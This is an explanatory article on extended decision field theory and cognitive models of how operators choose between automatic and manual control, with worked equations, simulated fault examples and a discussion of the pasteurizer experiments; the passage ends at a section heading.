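# Extended decision field theory and cognitive-architecture models of reliance on automation

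## What must a model of reliance on automation explain?

Extended decision field theory (EDFT) is a mathematical model of how a person supervising an automatic system repeatedly chooses between leaving it in control and taking over by hand. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built it from an older theory of how people deliberate over a single choice. Other researchers have modelled the same decisions with cognitive architectures, which are general computer simulations of human perception, memory and action. Both approaches belong to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and aim to predict when operators will use automation, when they will switch it off, and how long they will take to switch between the two.

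The setting is supervisory control, in which a machine does the moment-to-moment work while a person watches it and can step in. The usual laboratory example is a simulated orange juice pasteurizer. The operator tries to produce as much juice as possible without burning any or having to recycle it, which requires suitable settings for a juice pump, a steam pump and a heater. Either the operator or automatic controllers can choose those settings. A controller sometimes develops a fault and delivers something other than it should. The fault can also be on the manual side, in which case the operator does better to leave the automation on. The operator can switch between manual and automatic control at any time, so a session contains a long string of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next.

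Reliance is the observable act of using the automation or following its advice. Trust, as Lee and See (2004) define it in *Trust in Automation*, is the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. An operator can trust a controller and still not use it, for instance because there is no time to engage it. Self-confidence is the operator's estimate of how well they would do the task by hand. It rises and falls during a session, and Gao and Lee distinguish it from self-efficacy, an enduring personality trait.

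A model of reliance on automation must explain why people sometimes rely on it too much and sometimes too little. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave excessive reliance the name "misuse". "Disuse" is rejecting automation that would have served people well. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

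### Trust as a running average

The simplest account of how trust learns from experience is a rule for moving one number. Let T be trust on a scale from 0 to 1, and score each outcome of the automation as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

T(n) = T(n−1) + a[outcome − T(n−1)]

where a, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between trust and the latest outcome that trust closes at each step. Psychologists call this a delta rule; here the name will be simple trust updating. Take T = 0.8 and a = 0.2. A failure moves trust a fifth of the way towards 0, to 0.64. A success then moves it a fifth of the way towards 1, to 0.712. Two more successes give 0.770 and 0.816, so three good outcomes make up for one bad one.

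Over many steps, the rule makes trust a weighted average of past outcomes. The latest outcome has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. Trust therefore lags behind changes in the automation's performance, but it eventually comes close to the actual success rate. If the automation succeeds nine times in ten, T fluctuates around 0.9. The rule has only one parameter and a starting value, so a more elaborate model has to outperform it to justify its extra parameters.

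But T concerns only the automation, and the operator can also do the task by hand. Suppose two operators both have trust of 0.64, but one expects to succeed by hand nine times in ten and the other five times in ten. The first has good reason to take over and the second has none. Lee and See review a driving study with a similar result. Errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

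A trust value of 0.64 also does not determine what the operator will do. The operator might always pick the mode that currently looks better, pick each mode with a probability that depends on how good it looks, or stay with the current mode until the other looks much better. These policies produce very different behaviour from the same history of trust. Simple trust updating includes none of them, so a modeller has to add a choice rule.

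Adding a choice rule creates a less obvious problem, because the operator's choice can cut off the evidence used to update trust. Suppose the operator uses the automation whenever T is above 0.7. With the numbers above, a single failure lowers trust from 0.8 to 0.64, and the operator switches to manual control. If the only way to judge the controller is to run it, no more outcomes arrive. T stays at 0.64 and the operator never goes back, even if a technician repairs the fault a minute later. If a display instead shows how well the controller would be doing, the next success raises T to 0.712, and the operator returns to the automation after one trial. The learning rule and the choice rule are the same in both cases, but the updating equation assumes that outcomes keep arriving whatever the operator chooses.

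The last gap is that simple trust updating ignores the circumstances in which automation succeeds or fails. If a controller always succeeds when the incoming juice is warm and always fails when it is cold, and warm and cold juice alternate, then with a = 0.2, T settles into a swing between about 0.44 and 0.56, although the correct forecast is always either 0 or 1. An operator who remembered that the controller had failed with cold juice would use it only when the juice was warm, and would be right every time. People can do this, at least when the pattern is clear enough. Lee and See cite work by Victor Riley in which people went on relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. They also cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error. That result is hard to explain with any rule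 whose only input is how badly things went.

### What operators did in the pasteurizer

Most of the findings that later models were built to reproduce come from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994. Operators ran a simulated pasteurization plant with three controllers, each of which could be set to automatic or manual. They rated their trust and, in the later work, their self-confidence. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), covers the same series and reports four experiments.

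In the first experiment the effect of a fault on trust spread over several trials, whether the fault was passing or continuous. Lee and Moray summarised the course of trust with a time-series model, that is, a regression in which the previous value of a quantity helps to predict its present value. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapted the work for cockpits, restate the equation as

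trust(t) = 0.570 trust(t−1) − 0.740 fault(t) + 0.740(0.400) fault(t−1) + 0.062 performance(t) − 0.062(0.210) performance(t−1)

Trust here runs from 1 to 10, and performance is a percentage of the best the system could do. Faults of 15, 20, 30 and 35 per cent are coded 1 to 4, respectively. Each time step covers about six minutes.

It is worth putting numbers through this. Hold performance constant and let the largest fault occur in one trial only. Trust drops by 2.96 points at once. On the next trial it is still 0.50 points below where it began, then 0.29, then 0.16. If the same fault persists, trust keeps sinking, to 2.96 points below the start, then 3.46, then 3.75, on the way to a floor of about 4.13. So the largest part of the response is immediate, and a smaller part arrives late. (In the plant itself a fault would usually hurt performance as well, which would deepen the fall.)

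The coefficient of 0.570 on previous trust matches simple trust updating with a = 0.43. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding values from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. Earlier experience therefore affected current trust only through the previous trial, as in simple trust updating. The simple rule describes trust ratings in this one task fairly well.

It does much worse with what operators did. The second experiment brought in self-confidence, and operators' use of the automation followed the difference between the two ratings. When trust exceeded self-confidence they tended towards automatic control, and when self-confidence exceeded trust they tended towards manual. Two further terms were needed. Raeth and Reising give the form of the equation:

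use(t) = φ use(t−1) + A₁[trust(t) − self-confidence(t)] + A₂(individual bias) + A₃(random variation)

Here "use" is the percentage of control left to the automation, φ is the influence of previous use, and the A's are weights. Because the model includes previous use, two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can behave differently if one of them was already using automatic control. The bias term represents an operator's lasting preference for manual or automatic control. According to Lee's dissertation, a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. A third experiment, with different fault conditions, replicated the result, and the individual biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

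Those percentages are high partly because the model includes previous use, which predicts current use well wherever people seldom switch. The equation also doesn't explain why previous use should matter. The evidence for including self-confidence comes from more than one laboratory. *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a later master's thesis from Purdue University, fitted a quite different kind of statistical model to data from 340 participants and also found that decisions to rely on an autonomous system varied with the combination of trust and self-confidence.

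Gao and Lee, reviewing the 1994 results, also note that operators seldom engaged the automation for only part of a trial. They usually ran the whole trial either on automatic or by hand. If reliance rose in proportion to trust minus self-confidence, a small advantage for the automation would produce something like 55 per cent automatic control, and such values should be common, but they were rare. A logit function, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, describes the relationship better. The curve only describes the relationship, whereas a model of the decision should derive the curve's shape from how operators choose.

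In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked the automation more often when they distrusted it. Muir and Moray, who also studied trust in a process control simulation, found the same pattern, with operators using the automation they trusted and watching it less. Operators can therefore miss faults in a controller they trust. Simple trust updating counts every failure, which assumes that the operator is always watching.

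All of this evidence has limits. The pasteurizer is a microworld, a simplified copy of a real plant that keeps only the essentials so that experimenters can control it. The studies measured trust by asking participants to rate it with a number. The recovery of trust also varied from task to task, so a model with one fixed speed of recovery cannot fit all the results. After the automatic control of a pump improved, trust in it did not fully return, whereas in other studies that Gao and Lee cite, participants went back to automation as soon as it had recovered.

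### From belief to reliance and back

Lee and See arranged these findings in a loop. They based it on the work of the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. With automation, the operator first learns what the system does and how well, through a display, reputation or direct experience, and forms beliefs from this information. Trust is the attitude that develops from those beliefs, partly through reasoning and, in Lee and See's view, mainly through feeling. It then combines with self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation to produce an intention to rely on it or not. Time pressure or a mistake in setting up the system may still prevent the operator from carrying out that intention.

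Reliance also affects trust, because it changes what the operator can learn. An operator who distrusts the automation leaves it off and may then learn little about it, so trust has no chance to grow. Lee and See point out that a negligible difference in initial trust can therefore become a large one, which a model would miss if trust affected reliance but not the reverse. Suppose two operators differ just enough that one engages the automation and the other does not. The first sees it work and comes to trust it much more, while the second never sees it work and may come to trust it less. This may partly explain why individuals differ so much in these experiments.

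The loop diagram has no quantities, so a designer cannot use it to predict how many trials an operator will need to return to a repaired controller, or how large the initial difference between two operators must be before their behavior diverges. Quantitative models fall into three families, and each specifies a different part of the loop. In extended decision field theory (EDFT), beliefs about the automation and about manual control drive trust and self-confidence, and the operator changes mode only when the difference between trust and self-confidence crosses a threshold. In models built with ACT-R, a widely used cognitive architecture, relying and not relying are competing if-then rules, and the operator learns from results how useful each rule is. Instance-based learning models store episodes, each made up of a situation, a choice and an outcome, and the operator chooses by recalling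 how similar episodes turned out.

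## How does decision field theory describe a single choice?

Decision field theory, developed by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, is a mathematical account of how a person deliberates before choosing between options. Busemeyer and Diederich (2002), in *Survey of decision field theory*, trace it to a 1989 model of approach–avoidance conflict, in which the same option both attracts and repels a person. The word "field" refers to an earlier theory of conflict by Kurt Lewin. The 1989 model had no randomness, but a new version soon added it, and Busemeyer and Townsend's *Decision Field Theory* (1993) applied that version to choices with uncertain outcomes.

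Decision field theory is a sequential sampling model, in which a person takes in small, noisy pieces of evidence one after another and chooses when the total is large enough. Such models were already common in research on perception and memory, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science names decision field theory as the first to extend them to preferences. The encyclopedia also describes neural recordings that support the idea of sequential sampling. In a task with moving dots, activity in neurons that control eye movements rose faster when more of the dots were moving, but it always reached the same level just before the decision. This task tested visual judgment, and choosing between two courses of action could work differently.

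### Attention to what might go wrong

Gao and Lee illustrate the theory with an operator who must choose between automatic and manual control, knowing that one of the two will turn out to have a fault. The payoffs are:

| | Automation has a fault | Manual control has a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator chooses automatic | −500 | +500 |
| Operator chooses manual | +200 | −200 |

The numbers are arbitrary, except that the automation offers both the larger gain and the larger loss. Let w be the average weight the operator gives to an automation fault, so that a manual fault has weight 1 − w, and assume that each payoff is worth its face value to the operator. Then

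value of automatic = −500w + 500(1 − w) = 500 − 1000w

value of manual = 200w − 200(1 − w) = 400w − 200

The difference between them, automatic minus manual, is d = 700(1 − 2w). If w is 0.3, automatic control is worth 200 and manual control −80, so d is 280. If w is 0.5, both are worth 0, so d is 0. If w is above 0.5, d is negative because manual control is worth more.

Based on expected values alone, an operator with w = 0.3 should choose automatic control every time. In decision field theory, however, w is only an average. The weight at any moment is the attention the operator is giving to each event, and it shifts as the operator thinks about the controller failing, then about making a mistake by hand, then about the controller again.

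To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the operator thinks about only one event at each moment. When the operator thinks about an automation fault, automatic control looks 700 points worse than manual control (−500 against +200). When the operator thinks about a manual fault, automatic control looks 700 points better. With w = 0.3, seven moments in ten favour automatic control by 700 points and three in ten favour manual control by 700, so the average is 280 points in favour of automatic control. Each moment differs from this average because the operator's attention shifts between the two events, and that difference is the noise in the theory. Many other models of choice instead start with fixed values and add random error afterwards.

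### Preference and the threshold

These momentary comparisons add up to a preference, P. Positive values favour automatic control and negative values favour manual. At moment n,

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n−1) + d + ε(n)

where ε(n) is the noise and s is the growth–decay rate. The operator chooses automatic control as soon as P reaches a threshold θ, and manual control as soon as it reaches −θ. Between the two the operator goes on deliberating. Busemeyer and Townsend (1992), in *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory*, call θ an inhibitory bound, because it represents a resistance to acting which preference has to overcome.

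Preference begins at a value z, which need not be zero. An operator who has had good experiences with a controller might start partway towards choosing it.

The rate s determines how much weight earlier thoughts keep. If s is 0, nothing fades and P is a running total. Its average grows by d at every moment without limit, which Gao and Lee consider reasonable for quick, simple decisions but not for longer ones. If s is 0.1, each contribution keeps nine-tenths of its strength from one moment to the next, so recent thoughts matter most. A negative s gives the earliest thoughts the most influence.

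When s is between 0 and 1, average preference levels off. If it starts at z = 0, with d = 280 and s = 0.1, it is 280 after one moment, 532 after two and 759 after three. It settles at d/s, here 2,800, where the amount that fades each moment, sP, equals the amount that arrives, d.

If θ is 2,100, average preference reaches it on the fourteenth moment. If θ is 3,500, average preference never reaches it, and the operator chooses only when a chance run of similar thoughts carries P across either threshold.

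Old contributions to preference fade, as old outcomes do in simple trust updating, but their weights add up to 1/s instead of 1, so preference settles at d/s instead of d. Gao and Lee changed this weighting when they adapted the theory.

### Time, accuracy and inconsistency

The simplified example can show what the threshold does. Keep w at 0.3, let each moment add or subtract 700, and set both s and z to 0. Standard formulas for a random walk then give the following results:

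| Threshold | Chance of choosing automatic | Average number of moments before choosing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 700 | 70% | 1 |
| 1,400 | 84% | 3.4 |
| 2,100 | 93% | 6.4 |

With the lowest threshold, the operator acts on the first thought that comes to mind. A higher threshold takes longer to reach, but it makes the operator more likely to choose the higher-valued option, a relationship known as the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Busemeyer and Diederich suggest that people set a high threshold for important decisions and a low one when they are short of time, and that some people are habitually more impulsive than others.

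Busemeyer and Townsend proved that raising the threshold makes the favoured option more likely if preference starts at zero and its average drift points towards that option everywhere between the two thresholds. When d is positive, the drift condition holds if θ is less than d/s, the level where average preference settles. The result is not guaranteed for thresholds above that level.

The table also shows that the operator's choices are inconsistent. Even with the highest threshold, the operator takes manual control about 7 times in 100, although the payoffs and the average weight are the same every time. The starting point also affects the choice. With a threshold of 1,400, an operator who starts at +700 chooses automatic control 95 per cent of the time, compared with only 59 per cent for one who starts at −700.

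Decisions take longer when the options are closer in value. If w is 0.5, the two options are equally good, and the operator with a threshold of 2,100 needs nine moments on average instead of 6.4. Comparing expected values alone does not predict how long a decision takes.

People generally take less time to choose the option they choose more often, but in the random walk above, the average time is the same whichever option is chosen. Busemeyer and Diederich explain the difference in times with Diederich's later version of the theory, in which attention tends to start on the options' most important feature and then move to a lesser one. Most choices end early, in favour of the option that is better on the important feature. Only the slower choices last long enough for the lesser feature to affect them.

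The same version explains why people sometimes reverse their preferences under time pressure. Suppose someone choosing between two health insurance plans cares most about cost, and one plan is slightly cheaper but the other gives much better care. A person in a hurry may consider only cost and take the cheaper plan. Given more time, the same person also considers quality of care and takes the other plan.

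### When more time made choices worse

Busemeyer studied choices of this kind before the theory had its present form. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985), he asked six students to choose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and an uncertain one. The sure amount was a loss of 3 cents, nothing, or a gain of 3 cents. The uncertain amount averaged zero, with a standard deviation of either 5 or 50 cents. After every choice, the screen showed what the uncertain option would have paid, so the students learned about it from experience. They had one, two or three seconds to answer and lost 25 cents if they were late.

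Making the uncertain option more variable led all six participants to choose it more often when the alternative was a sure gain and less often when it was a sure loss. The sure amount therefore affected their choices less when the uncertain option was highly variable. Decision field theory predicts this because it makes the chance of choosing an option depend on the average difference between the options relative to the size of the noise, so more noise brings choices closer to 50:50. The result counts against models that give each option its own value and then add random error. In those models, greater variability should change the uncertain option's popularity in the same direction whatever the sure amount is.

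The effect of the time limit depended on how much the uncertain payoffs varied. When they varied little, participants chose the option with the higher average payoff 88.5 per cent of the time with a one-second limit, 92.0 per cent with two seconds and 93.7 per cent with three. When they varied a lot, that percentage fell as the limit grew, from 67.6 to 63.3 to 59.3.

So extra time does not always help. Busemeyer suggested that participants began with a bias towards whichever option the displayed sure amount favoured, and that this bias mattered less the longer they deliberated. For example, suppose the remembered payoffs vary so much that each step of the random walk is as likely to go towards the wrong option as the right one. A participant who starts one step towards the right option, with thresholds two steps either side of zero, chooses correctly 75 per cent of the time. With thresholds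 four steps either side, the figure drops to 62.5 per cent. However, Busemeyer introduced the bias to explain the experiment's result, so the experiment can't also test it.

### A test with playing cards

Dror, Busemeyer and Basola (1999), in *Decision making under time pressure*, ran a stricter test with a simplified blackjack game. On each trial, a student saw two cards of their own and one of the computer's, and decided whether to take another card. The extra card could improve their total but would lose the hand if it took them past 21. The risk of going over ranged from none, with a total of 11 or less, to certain with a total of 20. Each of the 32 students played the same 153 hands twice, once with instructions to take as long as they needed and once with instructions to answer as fast as possible.

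If time pressure lowers the threshold, choices should move towards 50:50. People in a hurry should therefore take fewer cards when the risk is low and more when it is high. Dror and colleagues found both effects. They subtracted the tendency to take a card under pressure from the tendency without it, on a log-odds scale. The difference was +0.56 for low-risk totals of 12 or 13 and −0.32 for high-risk totals of 18 or 19, and the contrast between the two was far larger than chance would produce (t = 10.08).

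This pattern rules out a switch under pressure to a rule of never risking 21, because people would then take fewer cards at every level of risk. Random guessing on some of the hurried trials could also pull choices towards 50:50. But guesses would be quick and often wrong for the level of risk, whereas in the data the choices that went against the level of risk were the slow ones, even under time pressure.

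Predicting decision times was the theory's hardest test. Dror and colleagues estimated seven parameters from 36 choice proportions and then used the same values to predict the times. As predicted, participants were slowest at middling levels of risk, time pressure shortened decisions most where they had been longest, and the slowest point shifted to higher totals when the computer's card was higher. The theory predicts only the pattern of times, because its unit of time is arbitrary. For decisions under time pressure, the researchers had to assume a lower threshold and also leave the computer's card out of the model, because participants in a hurry took almost no notice of it.

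### One choice at a time

Dror and colleagues never told participants what card they had drawn or who had won, so that the result of one hand would not change how people played the next. Each decision was therefore separate from the others, as the theory assumes.

The pasteurizer operator, by contrast, makes a series of decisions that affect one another. In decision field theory, the process ends when preference reaches a threshold. The outcome doesn't change w, and the equations don't determine z for the next choice. Someone modelling a whole session would have to set both again by hand after every decision.

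Gao and Lee point out that this gap is easy to miss because "dynamic" has two meanings. Decision field theory is dynamic because preference changes while a person deliberates. Psychologists also call decision making dynamic when a person makes a series of choices in a situation that changes, partly because of what that person has already done. Gao and Lee knew of no earlier work that had applied the theory to such a series of choices. They thought the theory was a good starting point because preference, like trust, changes gradually, fluctuates as attention moves between events, and depends at first on a bias that differs from person to person.

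## How does extended decision field theory link one choice to the next?

In extended decision field theory (EDFT), preference keeps changing after the operator has chosen a mode. The chosen mode also affects what the operator can observe, and those observations influence the next choice. To achieve this, Gao and Lee altered the level at which preference settles in the original theory and gave the operator beliefs that carry over from one decision to the next.

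The change to preference looks small. In the original theory, preference gains the full average difference between the options, d, at every moment, so on average it settles at d/s. Gao and Lee multiply d by the growth–decay rate s:

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n−1) + sd + ε(n)

Average preference now settles at d. With d = 280 and s = 0.1, as in the earlier example, that is 280 instead of 2,800. Gao and Lee chose this form because they assumed that an operator's preference would eventually match the true difference between the two modes.

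Gao and Lee also changed what d measures. In the original theory it comes from payoffs, which they found hard to define for the pasteurizer experiments. In EDFT it is the automation's capability minus the operator's manual capability. Capability is how well either can do the task at a given moment, on a scale from 0 to 1 in the examples below. The modeller has to supply both numbers, which Gao and Lee took from the timing and size of the faults. They acknowledge that human factors researchers have no standard measure of capability, and that a single number would be hard to estimate for a complex system.

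Removing the payoffs also removed most of the theory's treatment of risk. The equations that drive EDFT contain no payoffs, so if the capabilities are the same, an operator who could ruin a batch of juice has the same preference as one who could ruin the whole plant. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write that both versions of the theory account for risk through the values of the payoffs, but this is true only of the original. Unless the modeller builds the stakes into capability, they can affect only the threshold, which Gao and Lee expect to be higher for important or risky decisions. A higher threshold delays switching in both directions, so it would also make the operator slower to leave a failing controller when the stakes are high.

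### What the operator believes

The operator doesn't know the true capabilities and has a belief about each. If the operator can see how well a mode performs, belief moves part of the way towards that mode's latest capability:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁)[C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

If the operator can't see it, belief drifts back towards its starting value:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀)[B(0) − B(n−1)]

B is the belief about one of the modes, C is that mode's capability, and b₁ and b₀ are numbers of at least 1. If an operator starts with a belief of 1.0 in a controller whose capability has just fallen to 0.3, the fault is visible and b₁ is 2, belief falls to 0.65 at the first update and 0.475 at the second. If the operator switches the controller off when belief has reached 0.3, its performance is hidden. With b₀ at 50, belief then recovers a fiftieth of the remaining distance to 1.0 at each update, rising to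 0.314 and then 0.328.

The operator's choice can determine which of these equations applies. Gao and Lee call automation mode-independent if its performance is visible whether or not it is in use, and mode-dependent if its performance is visible only during use. An air traffic controller can see how the radar is working even while ignoring its information, but nobody can tell how well a photocopier sorts pages without running the sorter. Automation that gathers information therefore tends to be mode-independent, while automation that carries out actions tends to be mode-dependent. Manual control can also be either kind.

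The distinction also depends on the working routine. Gao and Lee treat the automation in their pasteurizer as mode-independent because every four-minute trial began on automatic and the automation's capability stayed the same during it, so operators always had a chance to observe that capability. Manual control was mode-dependent because operators had to take over to find out how well they would do.

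An operator who has switched off the automation could also hear about it from a colleague. EDFT models only one operator and leaves out such reports, but Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, separately model how trust in automation changes as team members interact.

### From belief to a change of mode

Belief about the automation feeds trust, and belief about manual control feeds self-confidence. With the subscripts A for automation and M for manual control, the equations are

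T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sBₐ(n) + ε(n)

SC(n) = (1 − s)SC(n−1) + sBₘ(n) + ε(n)

The noise ε(n) has a mean of zero and represents everything else that affects trust or self-confidence, such as a shift in the operator's attention. Gao and Lee say that s could differ between the two equations, but they use the same value for simplicity.

Preference is trust minus self-confidence, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

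P(n) = (1 − s)P(n−1) + s[Bₐ(n) − Bₘ(n)] + εₚ(n)

In this revised preference equation, the difference the operator perceives replaces the true difference d. If both modes are visible and b₁ is 1, each belief equals the capability at the previous step, and average preference settles at the true difference. The noise in trust and the noise in self-confidence each have variance σ². Gao and Lee add the two, so the noise in preference has variance 2σ². Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a 2005 model by van Maanen and van Dongen that also adapts decision field theory, subtracting trust in oneself from trust in the machine to decide whether the person or the machine should do a task.

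An operator on automatic switches to manual when preference falls below −θ and switches back when it rises above θ. Between the thresholds, the operator keeps the current mode. In the original theory, a person whose preference lies between the thresholds is still undecided, but in EDFT that person is already running the plant in one mode or the other. Two operators with the same preference can therefore be using different modes because they last crossed different thresholds.

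The model has six parameters. The table gives the values Gao and Lee used for the pasteurizer, where some operators heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant and others heard unrelated noise.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b₁ | How poorly the interface conveys capability when performance is visible; 1 means perfectly | 2 with informative sound, 10 with unrelated noise |
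| b₀ | How slowly belief returns to its starting value when performance is hidden | 50 |
| σ² | Variance of the noise in trust and in self-confidence | 0.1 with informative sound, 0.2 with unrelated noise |
| s | How much of the gap between trust and belief closes at each update | 0.5 |
| θ | How far preference must go in one direction before the operator changes mode | 0.27 |
| z | Preference at the start, equal to the starting belief in automation minus the starting belief in manual control | 0.3 |

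Gao and Lee count only five of these as free, because they calculate θ from the noise.

### Where simple trust updating fits in

Suppose that the automation's performance is always visible and the interface conveys it perfectly, so that b₁ is 1. Belief then equals the latest capability, and the trust equation becomes

T(n) = T(n−1) + s[Cₐ(n−1) − T(n−1)] + ε(n)

This is simple trust updating with added noise. The fraction a is now called s, and capability replaces an outcome scored as 1 or 0. Under these conditions, EDFT changes nothing else about how trust develops. Its other additions are that the operator compares trust with self-confidence, changes mode only when the difference crosses a threshold, and may be unable to observe the automation after switching it off.

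A less transparent interface changes how trust develops over time. When b₁ is greater than 1, the operator averages past capability twice, first to form a belief and then to form trust. With b₁ = 2 and s = 0.5, the two most recent capabilities each have a weight of 0.25 in current trust, and the two before them have weights of 0.19 and 0.13. In simple trust updating, the latest outcome always has the largest weight. With b₁ = 10 and the same s, the third most recent capability has the largest weight, so trust responds slowly at first and then more quickly.

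Like simple trust updating, EDFT takes no account of the circumstances in which automation fails, so the operator in the model can't learn to use a controller only for warm juice.

### A fault and a recovery, step by step

An example without noise shows how the parts work together. Manual capability stays at 0.7, while automation capability starts at 1.0, falls to 0.3 for three updates and then recovers. Both are always visible. Self-confidence starts and stays at 0.7, and trust starts at 1.0. The parameters are b₁ = 1, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27.

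| Update | Automation's capability | Trust | Preference | Mode after the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.300 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.650 | −0.050 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.475 | −0.225 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.388 | −0.312 | Manual |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.694 | −0.006 | Manual |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.847 | 0.147 | Manual |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.923 | 0.223 | Manual |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.962 | 0.262 | Manual |
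| 8 | 1.0 | 0.981 | 0.281 | Automatic |

In this example, the operator switches to manual control on the third update of the fault and returns to the automation on the fifth update after the recovery. The fault ends just as the operator takes over, so the operator spends the whole episode in the worse mode.

Part of the delay comes from the gradual change in trust and part from the threshold. With a threshold of zero, the operator would leave on the first update of the fault, as soon as trust fell below self-confidence, and return on the second update after the recovery. The other two updates of delay in leaving and three in returning come from the threshold. (Other models explain this inertia differently.)

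The operator takes longer to return to automation because the repaired automation's advantage barely exceeds the threshold. During the fault, preference approaches 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, well beyond −0.27. After the recovery, it approaches 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3, only slightly above 0.27. If the repair had restored capability to only 0.95, preference would approach 0.25, and without noise the operator would never return, even though the automation was still clearly better. Noise makes the operator much less likely to stay on manual permanently, because a chance rise in preference can carry it over the threshold.

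The outcome depends on self-confidence. If an operator's manual capability is only 0.3 and their self-confidence matches it, trust is the same at every step but never drops to 0.3, so the operator never stops using the automation.

A less transparent interface can hide a short fault from the operator. With b₁ = 2 and the same starting values, preference falls only to −0.18 before the automation recovers, and the operator never takes over. If the fault continued, the operator would take over on the fifth update with b₁ = 2 and on the eighteenth with b₁ = 10. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators could barely sense a gradual change in capability once b₁ reached 100.

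### How large is the threshold?

The thresholds that Gao and Lee report don't match the variance they give. They calculate the threshold θ as 1.9√(2σ²), which is the standard deviation of the noise in preference multiplied by a constant. For operators who heard informative sound, they give σ² as 0.1 and θ as 0.27, but a variance of 0.1 produces a threshold of 0.85. A threshold of 0.27 requires a standard deviation σ of 0.1, and so a variance of 0.01. They also tried a higher threshold of 5√(2σ²), which they report as 0.7. This also requires a standard deviation of 0.1, since a variance of 0.1 would produce 2.24. The paper probably gives a standard deviation and calls it a variance.

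Whether 0.1 is the standard deviation or the variance of the noise makes a great difference to behaviour. Suppose the automation's capability is 1.0 and the operator's is 0.7, the operator's beliefs about both are accurate, s is 0.5 and the noise is normally distributed. With σ = 0.1 and θ = 0.27, preference lies below −θ at about one update in 4,000, so the operator almost never abandons the better mode. With a variance of 0.1 and the same threshold, preference lies below −θ at about one update in seven, so the operator repeatedly switches off automation that works perfectly.

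Raising the threshold to 0.85 to match the larger variance lowers the figure to about one in 77. But with that threshold, the operator in the noise-free case above would never leave the faulty controller, no matter how long the fault lasted, because preference can't fall below −0.4.

### When the operator can't see the automation

If the automation in the worked case is instead mode-dependent, with b₀ = 50 and a starting belief of 1.0, the fault plays out as before, because the operator is still using the controller and can see it fail. On the third update the operator takes over with a belief of 0.3, and can no longer see the automation recover. Belief then returns towards 1.0, closing 2 per cent of the remaining gap at each update, and trust follows. Preference passes 0.27 on the 157th update after the takeover, compared with the fifth when the automation was visible.

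The delay depends almost entirely on b₀:

| b₀ | Updates before the operator returns |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 50 | 157 |
| 100 | 315 |

These figures assume no noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, an operator with b₀ = 50 would probably come back much sooner. Average preference has reached zero by the 43rd update, when there is about a one in 20 chance that noise will put the operator's preference above the threshold. That chance rises with every later update.

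With simple trust updating, as in the earlier example, the operator would never return. In EDFT the operator eventually tries the automation again whether or not a technician has fixed the controller, because the operator's belief recovers at the same rate in both cases. If the fault is permanent, the operator comes back after 157 updates, sees the controller fail, leaves again on the third update and begins another long wait. Without noise, this operator uses the broken controller about 2 per cent of the time.

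The starting belief therefore still matters after the operator has had plenty of experience. Suppose two operators begin with beliefs of 1.0 and 0.9 in the same mode-dependent controller, and both come to trust it fully over a long period of perfect performance. After the fault, both stop using it on the third update. The first operator returns to it after 157 updates. The second operator's belief drifts towards 0.9, so preference approaches 0.2 and, without noise, never reaches the threshold. The dividing line is a starting belief of 0.97, which is self-confidence plus the threshold. Lee and See's loop suggested that a negligible difference in initial trust could become a large difference in reliance, and EDFT lets a designer calculate where the split occurs. The model assumes that operators forget a long record of good performance and go back to their first impression, which may not be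 true of real operators.

Hidden manual performance can have the opposite effect and keep an operator on bad automation. Suppose an operator would achieve 0.7 by hand but believes the figure is 0.4, and cannot find out while the automation is running. If the automation falls permanently to 0.3, preference moves toward −0.1, which is not low enough to make the operator take over. The operator therefore never discovers that manual control would be more than twice as good. This is misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, caused by low self-confidence rather than high trust.

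It also helps explain why, in Gao and Lee's simulations, z had its main effect through the operator's starting beliefs. The direct effect of z on preference fades quickly. With s = 0.5, it halves at every update, leaving only 3 per cent after five. A starting belief about a hidden mode, by contrast, lasts as long as the mode stays hidden.

Gao and Lee compared the two kinds of automation in a simulation with b₁ = 1. Manual capability was constant and always visible, while automation outperformed manual control except during faults. Reliance was the same for both kinds until the automation recovered. After that, operators with mode-independent automation noticed the improvement sooner and were more likely to return to using the automation. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why the recovery of trust varied so much between earlier studies. This is plausible, but those studies also differed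 in their tasks. A direct test would keep the task the same and vary only whether operators could see the automation's performance while working by hand.

### A model that treats both modes alike

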